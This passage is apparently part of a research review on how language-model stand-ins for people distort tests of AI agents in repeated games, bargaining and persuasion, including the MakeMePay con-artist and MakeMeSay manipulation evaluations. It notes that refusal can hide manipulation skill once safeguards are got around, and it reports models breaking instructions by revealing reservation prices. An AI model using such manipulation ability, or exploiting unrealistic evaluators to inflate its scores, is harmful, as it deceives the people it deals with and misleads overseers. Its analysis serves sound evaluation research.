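
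Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so it is a good place to look for differences between simulated players and people. People typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, after cooperating 54% of the time in the round before. In the standard version of Affonso's game, two cooperators earn 3 points each, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 5, and two defectors earn 1 each. With these payoffs, an agent that defects in the last round would average about 3.3 points if its partner cooperates 57% of the time, 1.6 if the partner cooperates 15% of the time, and 1 if the partner never does. A test that used the 57% partner in place of a person would therefore overstate the payoff from defecting in the last round, and one that used the partner who never cooperates would understate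 it.

None of these models had instructions to imitate a particular kind of person. Affonso planned tests with personality prompts but did not run them at scale, so the survey describes a simulated player's starting behavior, before a persona prompt has any effect.

### The right average from the wrong players

Some researchers report good agreement between simulated players and people, for example in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). But a simulated population can match people's average cooperation without containing the same kinds of player.

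In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as players. Each player chose one move to play against all her neighbours in a network. They tried nine open models and continued with Llama 4, which came closest to people. The network stayed fixed in two conditions, and the neighbours changed every round in two others.

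| Network | People's cooperation | Llama 4's cooperation | Spread among people | Spread among Llama 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Uneven network, fixed | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
| Regular grid, changing | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Uneven network, changing | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates. Llama 4 was less cooperative than people in three of the four conditions. This is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its resemblance to people, but it shows that simulated players are not always too cooperative. The narrow spread is the more consistent error, and it resembles the bunching of simulated choices in guessing games. Varying the temperature at random did not widen the spread,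 and three personas gave similar results.

The simulated players also reacted to their neighbours differently than people did. On the fixed grid, as more neighbours cooperated, the chance that a player who had defected would then cooperate moved in opposite directions for simulated players and people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the players with ones who chose at random. The distribution of cooperation rates came closer to the human one in some conditions, but the players still reacted to their neighbours differently than people did.

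Small models can fail to reproduce people's tendency to cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and two other models cooperated more when partners changed. Each model had only one run per version, so the exact rates are unreliable, but Qwen 2.5 was clearly not responding to its partner, since it never defected in 200 rounds.

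### Noticing that the other player has changed

An agent may cooperate for a while and then start to exploit its partner, and its score then depends on how soon the partner notices. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, studied this by having an opponent switch strategy mid-game. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover, compared with 5.4 for people. In an earlier tournament against 240 classical strategies, language models did at least as well as the best of them.

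If this holds more widely, stand-ins will make a treacherous agent's score too low, just as fast pattern-finders do in rock-paper-scissors. But the evidence is thin. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction states the opposite result, that models adapt more slowly. The reported payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the game's rules. A player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 3.66 points, but the paper reports an average of 4.01 for the model. The cooperation rate and the average score might cover different parts of the game, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

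### What surplus cooperation does to a score

With the payoffs from Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, we can calculate how such differences affect a test. The table gives the expected total payoff for three simple agents when each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The last column uses the strategy shares estimated for people who played people, and assumes that everyone follows their strategy without mistakes.

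| Tested agent | Against constant cooperators | Against tit-for-tat players | Against constant defectors | Against the estimated mix of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 185 | 105 | 85 | 119 |
| Always cooperates | 150 | 150 | 0 | 142 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 150 | 68 | 146 |

Stand-ins that always cooperate inflate the defecting agent's score by 66 points and the tit-for-tat agent's by only 4. The defector therefore leads tit-for-tat by 35 points with these stand-ins but trails it by 26 with people. The test also hides the advantage of tit-for-tat, which has nothing to retaliate against and so earns exactly as much as an agent that never retaliates.

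Stand-ins that retaliate correct the first error but not the second. Against tit-for-tat players, the defector rightly comes last, but the other two agents still tie at 150. Their scores differ only when some counterparts defect without provocation. In the experiment without messages, 40% of people seemed to play that way and GPT-5.2 never did. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also retaliated against nearly every defection in Affonso's survey. With models like these as stand-ins, the agent that benefits most from their lack of realism may therefore be one that trusts everybody rather than one that exploits everybody.

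Players' mistakes also affect how well tit-for-tat does. People who played other people departed from their estimated strategies in about 9% of choices. Including such mistakes in the calculation cuts tit-for-tat's lead over constant defection from 26 points to about 3, because a tit-for-tat agent answers every accidental defection with one of its own, which can lead to repeated retaliation. GPT-5.2 made such mistakes in only about 3% of choices, so a test with it would make tit-for-tat look safer than it is with people.

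## Bargaining: simulated negotiators who concede early or never agree

A bargainer has to decide how much to concede and when, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma only chooses between two moves. Suppose the owner of a house will accept no less than $225,000, and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side normally keeps its own secret. The prices in between form the zone of possible agreement, where a deal leaves both sides better off than walking away. At $228,000, the seller gets $3,000 more than her minimum and the buyer pays $7,000 less than his maximum.

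The seller might open at $240,000 and the buyer at $215,000. An opening offer is called an anchor because it tends to pull the final price toward it. A concession is a move toward the other side's price. If the buyer goes up to $222,000, he has conceded $7,000, and the seller can guess that he will go higher.

If a simulated seller reveals her reservation price, any competent buyer can take the whole $10,000 surplus. Researchers have found that some language models give in this easily, while others almost never agree to a deal.

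### The same house, sold by people and by models

*Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) had people bargain over a house with exactly these reservation prices. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses had sold for. Their bonus depended on the price, and they got none if they failed to agree. They forfeited their earnings if they told the other side their private value.

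The two sides talked over an audio call in 178 negotiations and exchanged only numbers in 230. The average prices were almost the same, $229,800 and $229,900, near the middle of the zone. But people who could talk agreed 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the others, and their prices varied much less, with a standard deviation of $3,100 instead of $10,400. Some pairs who exchanged only numbers must have settled outside the zone, at a loss to one side, because prices that all lie within its $10,000 range cannot have a standard deviation above $5,000.

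Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, gave similar instructions to four small OpenAI models and had each model bargain with itself 100 times. To compare the models' concessions with those in the human records, they fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance the bargainer moves in total, a sets how abruptly she moves, and c sets when. More than half of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/|a| rounds. If the negotiation lasts T rounds, the rigidity index is

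1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T).

The measure is close to 1 for a bargainer who holds firm and then concedes in a short burst, and close to 0 for one who concedes steadily throughout. The table shows the results for negotiations in ordinary language, with prices in thousands of dollars.

| Bargainers | Middle of buyer's curve | Middle of seller's curve | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
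|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 230.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 228.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 226.3 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 225.0 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 225.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People and models differed most clearly in the final prices. People split the $10,000 about evenly, while sellers played by three of the four models got 13% of it or less. The model sellers timed their concessions roughly as people did, but the model buyers conceded much more gradually. The rigidity figures are less reliable than the prices, because many different four-parameter curves can fit five or six rounds of offers. Shah and colleagues also list about five rounds for people who exchanged only numbers, although Heddaya and colleagues counted an average of 18 new offers in that format. Shah and colleagues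 may have used only part of the data or counted rounds differently.

Shah and colleagues call the middle of the curve the "anchor" and conclude that people anchor near the middle of the zone, while model buyers anchor at the seller's minimum. But these figures are not opening offers, so they don't show whether people or models open more aggressively. If they were opening offers, human buyers would have opened above human sellers, but Heddaya and colleagues report early offers as low as $170,000 from buyers and as high as $270,000 from sellers.

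Sellers played by three of the models often disclosed their reservation prices early in the conversation, against their instructions. The paper does not report how often this happened. Disclosure would have cost people their earnings, which gave them a strong reason to keep quiet that the models lacked.

The model buyers may have favored $225,000 because their prompts gave it as the target price. Shah and colleagues ran a further experiment that varied how urgently each side needed a deal and what alternatives it had. The buyer prompts printed for that experiment name $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, as the target. If the prompts for the main comparison did the same, the buyers were following an instruction rather than failing to judge what the house was worth.

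In the further experiment, the balance of power had little consistent effect on prices. When the prompts included a description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was between $233,800 and $235,000. The description mattered more for GPT-4.1-mini, whose median was at least $230,000 in every scenario with it and $225,000 in every scenario without it. Adding or removing such background could therefore move the price by at least half the width of the zone.

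A simulated negotiator can make a tested AI's earnings too high or too low, depending on which role it plays. If GPT-4o-mini plays a seller who gives in at $225,000, a tested buyer can earn $10,000, about twice what buyers typically got from people. If it plays a buyer who will not go above $225,000, a tested seller will earn less than it would from people. Games between copies of one model can't distinguish a weak seller from a stubborn buyer, because both produce the same price.

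### Concessions that bring nothing back

A skilled negotiator gives way on things she cares little about and asks for something valuable in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether the open model Qwen3-235B does this by having it bargain with itself over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side had its own private priorities among them. In some conditions, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

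The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities, but sellers used this knowledge mainly to please buyers. When only the seller received the list, her average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers who did not.

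The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. An agent could score well against such a simulated negotiator just by naming an extreme price first. First offers influence people too, but the experiment included no people, so it can't show how much the simulated negotiator would exaggerate the effect.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included 216 people in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while a chip of any other colour has a private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, making nine offers in total. If both of the other players accept an offer, one of them is chosen at random to make the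 trade. People kept their gains as a bonus.

The researchers repeated the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to each combination of values the others might have. Whenever someone accepts or rejects an offer, the program rules out the combinations that conflict with that decision. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows the results with three colours.

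| Group | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o players achieved total gains close to those of people, but GPT-4o proposers kept only about a third as much per trade as human proposers did. They sometimes proposed trades at a loss, despite being instructed not to. Testing with GPT-4o players would therefore probably overstate how much an agent that mostly waits for good offers would earn among people.

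Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, had a different problem. About 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one other chip. That ratio is close to the human average, but such small trades produced much lower total gains. A tester would need to check both the ratio and the total to detect the problems in all three models, because GPT-4o would pass a check of the total alone.

The Bayesian agents' high total also depended on trading with each other. Each one assumes that the others will accept any trade that benefits them, which is true of Bayesian agents, but people sometimes declined profitable trades. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so nobody knows how much of its advantage a Bayesian agent would keep when trading with people.

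### Five parties who almost never agree

The simulated negotiators that Andric studied conceded too little. In each of three scenarios, a regulator and four interest groups negotiate a rule over 15 turns, and the regulator decides any issues still open after the last turn. The first scenario concerns limits on banks' trading and has a divided industry. The second is the same except that the industry is united. The third concerns who should lose power first in an electricity emergency.

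On each turn, one party chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gives a short reason. Software classifies the ending from the last ten turns. The ending is a compromise if at least 30% of those moves are concessions and the concessions come from at least two parties. It is a consensus if at least 80% of the moves are concessions or support, including every move in the final round. Otherwise, if nobody has exited, the negotiation has ended without agreement.

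Andric ran each scenario 15 times per model in up to three conditions. In the baseline, the model replied directly. In the second, it used its developer's reasoning mode, which lets it think privately before answering. In the third, it kept a private notebook with five entries: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues.

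| Model | Agreements, baseline | Agreements, reasoning mode | Agreements, notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | not available | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Reasoning produced no agreements in 135 runs, but it did change how the negotiations looked. Andric measured the variety of moves within a run as

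−Σ p(m) · log₂ p(m) / log₂ 5,

where p(m) is the share of turns on which a party chose move m. The result is 0 if every move is the same and 1 if all five are equally common. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 0, because it countered on every turn of every run. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek with reasoning averaged 0.54, well within the range of the notebook runs. At least one party softened its position in 14 of DeepSeek's 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. A tester who checked only for varied behaviour would have approved it, yet all 15 runs ended in the same way.

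The software might have missed agreements if the parties agreed in words but still chose "counter", so Andric read the closing turns of those 15 DeepSeek runs. In each one, at least one party was still rejecting another's core demand. When Andric reran DeepSeek and allowed it to reason at greater length, only 2 of 45 runs ended in agreement.

Several further experiments, mostly with Gemini, narrowed down why the notebook helped. Longer answers, free-form private notes, notebooks with other headings, and higher temperature made no difference. A ready-made summary of each party's concessions also failed, and led Gemini to counter on every turn. The models reached agreement only when they wrote the notes on the negotiation themselves. Removing the word "concessions" from the notebook did not change this, so the effect did not come merely from a hint in the headings.

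Andric also wrote simple programs to play all five parties in the first scenario. One type becomes more likely to concede as time runs out. It concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β varies from party to party. With β = 1, a party concedes 20% of the time on turn 3 and 80% on turn 12. These programs reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Another type, which conceded only after another party had done so, never reached agreement, even though many of its runs included some softening, much like DeepSeek's. This suggests that the models lacked a tendency to concede first as the deadline approached.

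### Ruling out implausible endings

Andric had no human results for these scenarios, so the paper uses a weaker test that can rule out a simulated population but cannot validate it. In documented negotiations among several parties, people sometimes agree and sometimes do not. A population therefore fails the test if its rate of either disagreement or compromise is almost certainly close to 100%.

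If all n runs end the same way, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of that ending is

n / (n + 1.96²).

This gives 80% for 15 runs and 97% for the 135 reasoning runs together. For comparison, Andric cites a 16% average rejection rate in ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. When US agencies negotiate rules with interested parties, about a third of the proceedings reach full consensus.

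If people failed to agree two thirds of the time in Andric's scenarios, 15 failures in a row would happen only 0.2% of the time. If being able to leave the decision to the regulator raised their failure rate to 95%, 15 failures in a row would happen 46% of the time, so a single set of 15 runs would prove little. But even at a 95% failure rate, 135 failures in a row would be very unlikely.

Gemini with the notebook also fails the test because almost all of its runs ended in compromise, so the notebook replaced one implausible population with another. GPT-5.2 agreed in just over half of its notebook runs, which is not extreme enough to fail, but passing doesn't show that people would agree equally often.

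### Could holding out be rational?

Andric gives three reasons for treating the universal disagreement as a failure to act like people, rather than as sensible play by parties that lose nothing by waiting for the regulator to decide. First, the hand-coded programs often agreed under the same rules, so holding out is not the only reasonable approach. Second, a party that was rationally holding out should repeat its position, but DeepSeek's parties explored and softened. Third, the same models usually agreed when they kept the notebook.

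These replies show that agreement was possible, but not that it was better for the parties. The scenarios assign no payoffs to outcomes, so nobody can calculate whether a party gains by conceding. The hand-coded programs concede because Andric wrote them to concede. The prompt tells all parties that the regulator will decide open issues "based on positions taken", which gives each one a good reason to keep stating its core demand until the end. Even DeepSeek's behaviour fits this explanation, since a party that wants to look reasonable might give way on small points and hold firm on the main one.

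The objection is therefore partly right, and having people play the same scenarios would settle it. If people also left nearly everything to the regulator, the models' behaviour would be realistic. Until that is tested, these populations would be poor counterparts for measuring an agent's skill at reaching agreement, because almost any agent would look incapable of it against the baseline models and even a clumsy one could look effective against Gemini with the notebook.

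### A counterpart that follows a rule

A tester can avoid some of these problems by letting a fixed rule decide what the counterpart does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, did this in TERMS-Bench, a test of bargaining over a single price. The counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A statistical rule chooses each of its moves, and GPT-5.2 only puts the move into words. After its opening offer, the counterpart sets each new price by

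new price = last price − λ · (last price − reservation price) + random noise,

within limits that stop it from retreating or passing its reservation price. The size of λ depends on its urgency, its stance and how much the agent has conceded. With λ = 0.2, a simulated seller who last asked for $240,000 and has a minimum of $225,000 would next ask for about $237,000. The counterpart never accepts an offer beyond its reservation price. It accepts other offers with a probability that rises as the offer improves and time runs out.

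The six versions of the counterpart differ in how strongly they react to the agent's behaviour, how honestly their wording reflects their stance, and how noisy or hostile they are. Each of 13 language models played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no zone of possible agreement. Where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time, but the share of the zone they captured varied much more. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% of these negotiations and captured 52% of the zone on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% and captured 69%. GPT-4o-mini captured only 19%, less than a simple program that moved 1% of the remaining distance toward its own limit with each offer.

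The pricing rule makes these scores much easier to interpret than scores against a language model. Every agent faces the same counterparts, and the tester knows their hidden limits, so a bad result can't be due to an unusually stubborn counterpart. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a newer model would change the counterpart's wording but not its pricing rule. The tester can also compute the best possible strategy against the rule, and the strongest agents earned about 77% of what that strategy would.

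Knowing the counterpart's hidden state also lets researchers detect weaknesses that would otherwise be hard to see. All 13 models captured less of the zone when the counterpart's wording gave honest clues to its stance than when it revealed little. The difference ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points, and for four models it could be due to chance.

This control also makes the counterpart less like a person. The rule responds to the agent's offers and concessions but appears to ignore the agent's arguments. When the human house buyers and sellers could talk, by contrast, they were more likely to agree, and their prices varied much less. Some of those people must also have mistakenly accepted a price beyond their own limit, which the rule never does. An agent's skill at explaining, reassuring or exploiting confusion therefore has little or no effect on its score.

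Zhang and colleagues based the rule on bargaining research rather than fitting it to records of people bargaining. They note that their optimal strategy is optimal only against this rule and is "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation". In a second version of the test, they used price histories of 831 products sold on Amazon, and 11 models kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the counterpart followed the same rule, so this shows only that the ranking holds when prices change. They leave studies with people for later work.

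## Persuasion: artificial targets and real listeners

The counterpart in TERMS-Bench sets its prices regardless of the agent's arguments. In a persuasion test, the agent has little besides arguments, so its score depends on how hard the counterpart is to persuade. Some tests use a counterpart that is easy to persuade, while others use one that almost nothing will persuade.

### Games between two models

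OpenAI developed two tests in which one model tries to influence another. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and a second model plays the "mark", who has $100 and can give away any part of it. *Make Me Pay*, a version in the public test library Inspect Evals, describes the aim as testing whether one AI system can talk another into donating money. Taken literally, this aim does not include persuading people.

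The tester can choose among three marks. The default mark is cautious with money but not overly suspicious. The guarded one has been warned that the other player will try to deceive it and told not to give money for any reason. The generous one wants to give its money away as soon as possible. A con artist will presumably get far more from the generous mark than from the guarded one, and nothing in the test shows which mark is most like the people a real con artist would meet.

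In MakeMeSay, the tested model has a secret codeword and tries to get the other player to say it within 30 turns. The model wins if the other player says the word first and then can't identify it as the codeword. Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay* describes this as a test of the ability to produce persuasive or manipulative text, with a target "simulating a human". This description comes closer to a claim about people. OpenAI reported win rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for its successor o1. *Persuasion & manipulation*, from the risk tracker TakeOverBench, uses MakeMeSay to measure persuasion mainly because OpenAI had adopted it, but also urges researchers to test new models on humans.

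### A low score can mean a refusal

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests, including both games, on the same 15 models. GPT-4.1-mini played the target wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first in at least one test. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and it was zero among the five strongest models.

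Refusals are one reason the tests disagree. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every MakeMeSay game and nearly every MakeMePay conversation, which put it near the bottom of both rankings, although it was among the top two in four of the five tests of honest persuasion. In another test the models had to write paragraphs supporting a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of them. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. A model that scores low on such a test may therefore be very good at manipulation if someone gets around its safeguards. But leaving out the direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

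The choice of target seems to matter less as long as the target is an ordinary model with an ordinary prompt. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, about as well as when they repeated the tests unchanged. The persona may matter more. In a test about eating less meat, the rankings from an easily persuaded persona and a stubborn one correlated at −0.30, though some of that is noise because there were only 40 conversations per model and persona.

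*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* proposes to avoid the problem by counting a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not the simulated person changes their mind. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's willingness to persuade, but it doesn't show how well the attempts would work on real people.

### A bot that responds only to facts

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, gave human persuaders and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the same task with three kinds of target. They wanted to know whether o3 can use theory of mind (the ability to reason about other minds) to work out what someone else knows and wants, and then plan what to tell them.

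The persuader and the target discuss three policy proposals (A, B and C) on a topic such as AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about their effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target lacks four of the facts and at first prefers C. If it learned all four, it would choose B. It chooses A only if it learns the right two facts and does not learn the wrong ones.

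In one example, the target likes both safety and fast development. The persuader should tell it that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but should not mention the advantages of B, because the target will choose B if it learns of them.

In half of the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other half this is hidden, so the persuader has to ask. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

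(7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts then come up. Their product peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6.

In Experiment 1 the target was a bot. GPT-4o sorted each incoming message by whether it disclosed a fact or asked a question, but the bot chose by a fixed rule and gave prewritten replies. It always picked the proposal that best fitted its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully and treated every fact it was told as true, but it never volunteered information. Because the bot was not a language model given a persona prompt, its results are not direct evidence of how that kind of simulated person would behave.

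### People in the bot's place

In Experiment 2, people took the bot's role, with its values and its partial knowledge, and earned a bonus for making the best choice by those values. In Experiment 3, they acted on their own views, which they had reported in a survey. Nobody knew whether the persuader was a person or a model. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

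| Target | Target's mind | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% of 202 games | 6% of about 200 |
| Bot | Shown | 22% of 199 | 65% of about 200 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% of 44 | 51% of 43 |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 35% of 62 | 66% of 35 |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 37% of 57 | 43% of 23 |
| People with their own views | Shown | 54% of 48 | 94% of 18 |

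The first experiment had 124 human persuaders. The second had 152 participants and the third 79, counting persuaders and targets together.

When the target's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance against the bot. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, and revealing five facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time. Human persuaders asked more questions and revealed only 2.5 facts, but these were often the right ones. With human targets, o3 had a higher success rate than human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's mind. When the mind was hidden, the lead was 17 percentage points in Experiment 2, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and only 6 points in Experiment 3.

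Even so, the bot clearly distorted the comparison. In the hidden games, people outscored o3 by 23 points when the target was the bot but scored 17 points lower than o3 when the target was a role-playing human, a swing of 40 points. If the games are treated as independent, the standard error of that swing is about 11 points. It remains uncertain whether the ranking reverses, but a tester who used only the bot would have badly misjudged the gap between people and o3.

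The researchers also excluded every game in which the human target's first choice, before hearing from the persuader, did not match the target's values. This removed half of the completed games in Experiment 2 and 61% in Experiment 3. The mismatches in Experiment 3 may only mean that the survey measured people's values poorly. But in Experiment 2, the remaining people had begun by reasoning like the bot, so an unselected group would probably differ from it even more.

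### Why the bot gives o3 too low a score

If the role-playing people are the population of interest, the bot understated o3's score by 45 points in the hidden games and human persuaders' score by 5. When the target's mind was visible, it understated o3's score by 1 point and human persuaders' by 13. The size of the error therefore depended on who was persuading and what they knew.

A target that responds only to facts can't be swayed in the other ways people can, such as by finding a persuader likeable or authoritative, or by coming to care about something new. A persuader who wins some people over in these ways gets no credit for it, which lowers the score most for persuaders who rely least on choosing the right facts.

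Moore and colleagues checked this by working out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, human persuaders persuaded 34% of people, and the same conversations would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time. For o3, the figures were 51% and 2%. In Experiment 3, o3 persuaded 66% of people overall, and the same conversations would have persuaded the bot in 12% of games.

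Human persuaders had succeeded 29% of the time against the actual bot, so they must have changed their approach when they talked to people. They asked 6.1 questions per hidden game with the bot but 1.6 with role-playing humans. o3 cut its questions from 4.7 to 0.4 and still persuaded half of its targets. Persuaders adapt to their targets, so a fixed set of transcripts can't replace a live test.

In Experiment 2, people's choices were almost always at least as good as the bot's would have been. They made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games. In another 20%, they chose differently, but their choice was just as good given what they knew. The bot always kept its first choice in such ties, whereas a person might reasonably give the persuader what he wanted when they lost nothing by it. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better for them in light of all the facts. It would therefore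 be too simple to call the bot rational and people gullible, and none of these results show o3 talking people into choices against their assigned values.

People also tell a persuader things without being asked. Someone who opens with "which option is best for the environment?" has revealed what she values. o3 had to draw this information out of the bot, and it was bad at that. But this difference can't account for all of o3's success with people. If it did, o3 would have used what it learned to pick the right facts, and the same conversations would have persuaded the bot too. In one conversation in Experiment 3, for instance, o3 tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

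The bot isolates the ability to plan around another mind, as its designers needed. The April 2025 model o3 either lacked that ability or did not use it. Its low score is misleading only if someone reads it as a forecast of how o3 would do with people.

Targets played by language models may also be too rational. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* that large models playing a court revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes, and that small persuader models learned more from practising on a mix of less rational targets. But the models playing the court read evidence from old trials, with no persuader addressing them. When a persuader takes part in the conversation, simulated targets can instead be less rational than people.

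### Following a belief turn by turn

Most persuasion studies ask people for their opinion once before the conversation and once after it. In a second study, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, introduced PersuasionTrace, a system that also asks after every message from the persuader. People rated their agreement with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if they had started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The overall effect is

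(final rating − first rating) · s,

where s is 1 if GPT-5 argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. The researchers analysed 255 conversations in all, each with a different person. In the standard version, GPT-5 sent four messages.

The turn-by-turn ratings of 84 people fell into two groups. In one, 44 people moved by an average of 4 points. In the other, 40 people moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. A simulated target that always moved about 23 points would match the overall average but behave like hardly any of these people. The researchers used a method that always divides data into groups, so the result does not prove that there are two kinds of listener, and they caution that the split mostly reflects how far people moved.

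Plainly prompted simulated targets also failed by responding more to repetition than to arguments. The researchers wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeats one sentence, "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. On average, it moved a plain simulated target 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. One target started at 3% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Its agreement stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after the repeated sentence. The naive persuader was apparently arguing against the claim, so the target moved in the wrong direction. Confusion may explain some of these jumps better than persuasion does.

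Yet repetition also worked in the intended direction. The researchers compared the naive persuader with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each target. The naive persuader ranked second of six with the plain target, and first when the plain target's prompt also described how the relevant beliefs were connected. The researchers did not test the naive persuader on people, so its effect on them is unknown, but a test in which a repeated sentence beats most leading models is not a credible measure of persuasive skill.

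The plain targets were also easier to persuade in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, one with the belief network in its prompt moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favour and did not move when GPT-5 argued against. A persuader's score with such a target depends heavily on which side the persuader argues.

### A target made of linked beliefs

The alternative target in PersuasionTrace stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network outside the language model. The network consists of statements, each with a probability, and links that specify how the probability of one statement depends on the others. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, with an average of three to four beliefs per network.

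Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target thinks social media make people stupid with probability 0.8 if short videos shorten attention spans, and with probability 0.3 if they don't. If it gives the statement about attention spans a probability of 0.4, its belief in the main claim is

0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.50.

A persuader who raises the belief about attention spans to 0.6 thereby raises the main one to 0.60, without having to mention it.

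Each turn has three steps. A language model first splits the persuader's message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction and how strongly, and how much the claim appeals to logic, emotion or authority. The program then nudges the probabilities in the network, so the program rather than the language model determines how far the target is persuaded. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Targets start with different opinions, and each is susceptible to logic, to emotion or to authority.

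With this target, the naive persuader moved beliefs less than GPT-5 did and came last of the six. The gap between arguing for and against the same claim was half as large as with the plain target. GPT-5.4 then read 50 conversations of each kind, including the turn-by-turn ratings, and scored how human the target seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 |
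| Real people | 80.0 |
| Plain prompt | 64.7 |
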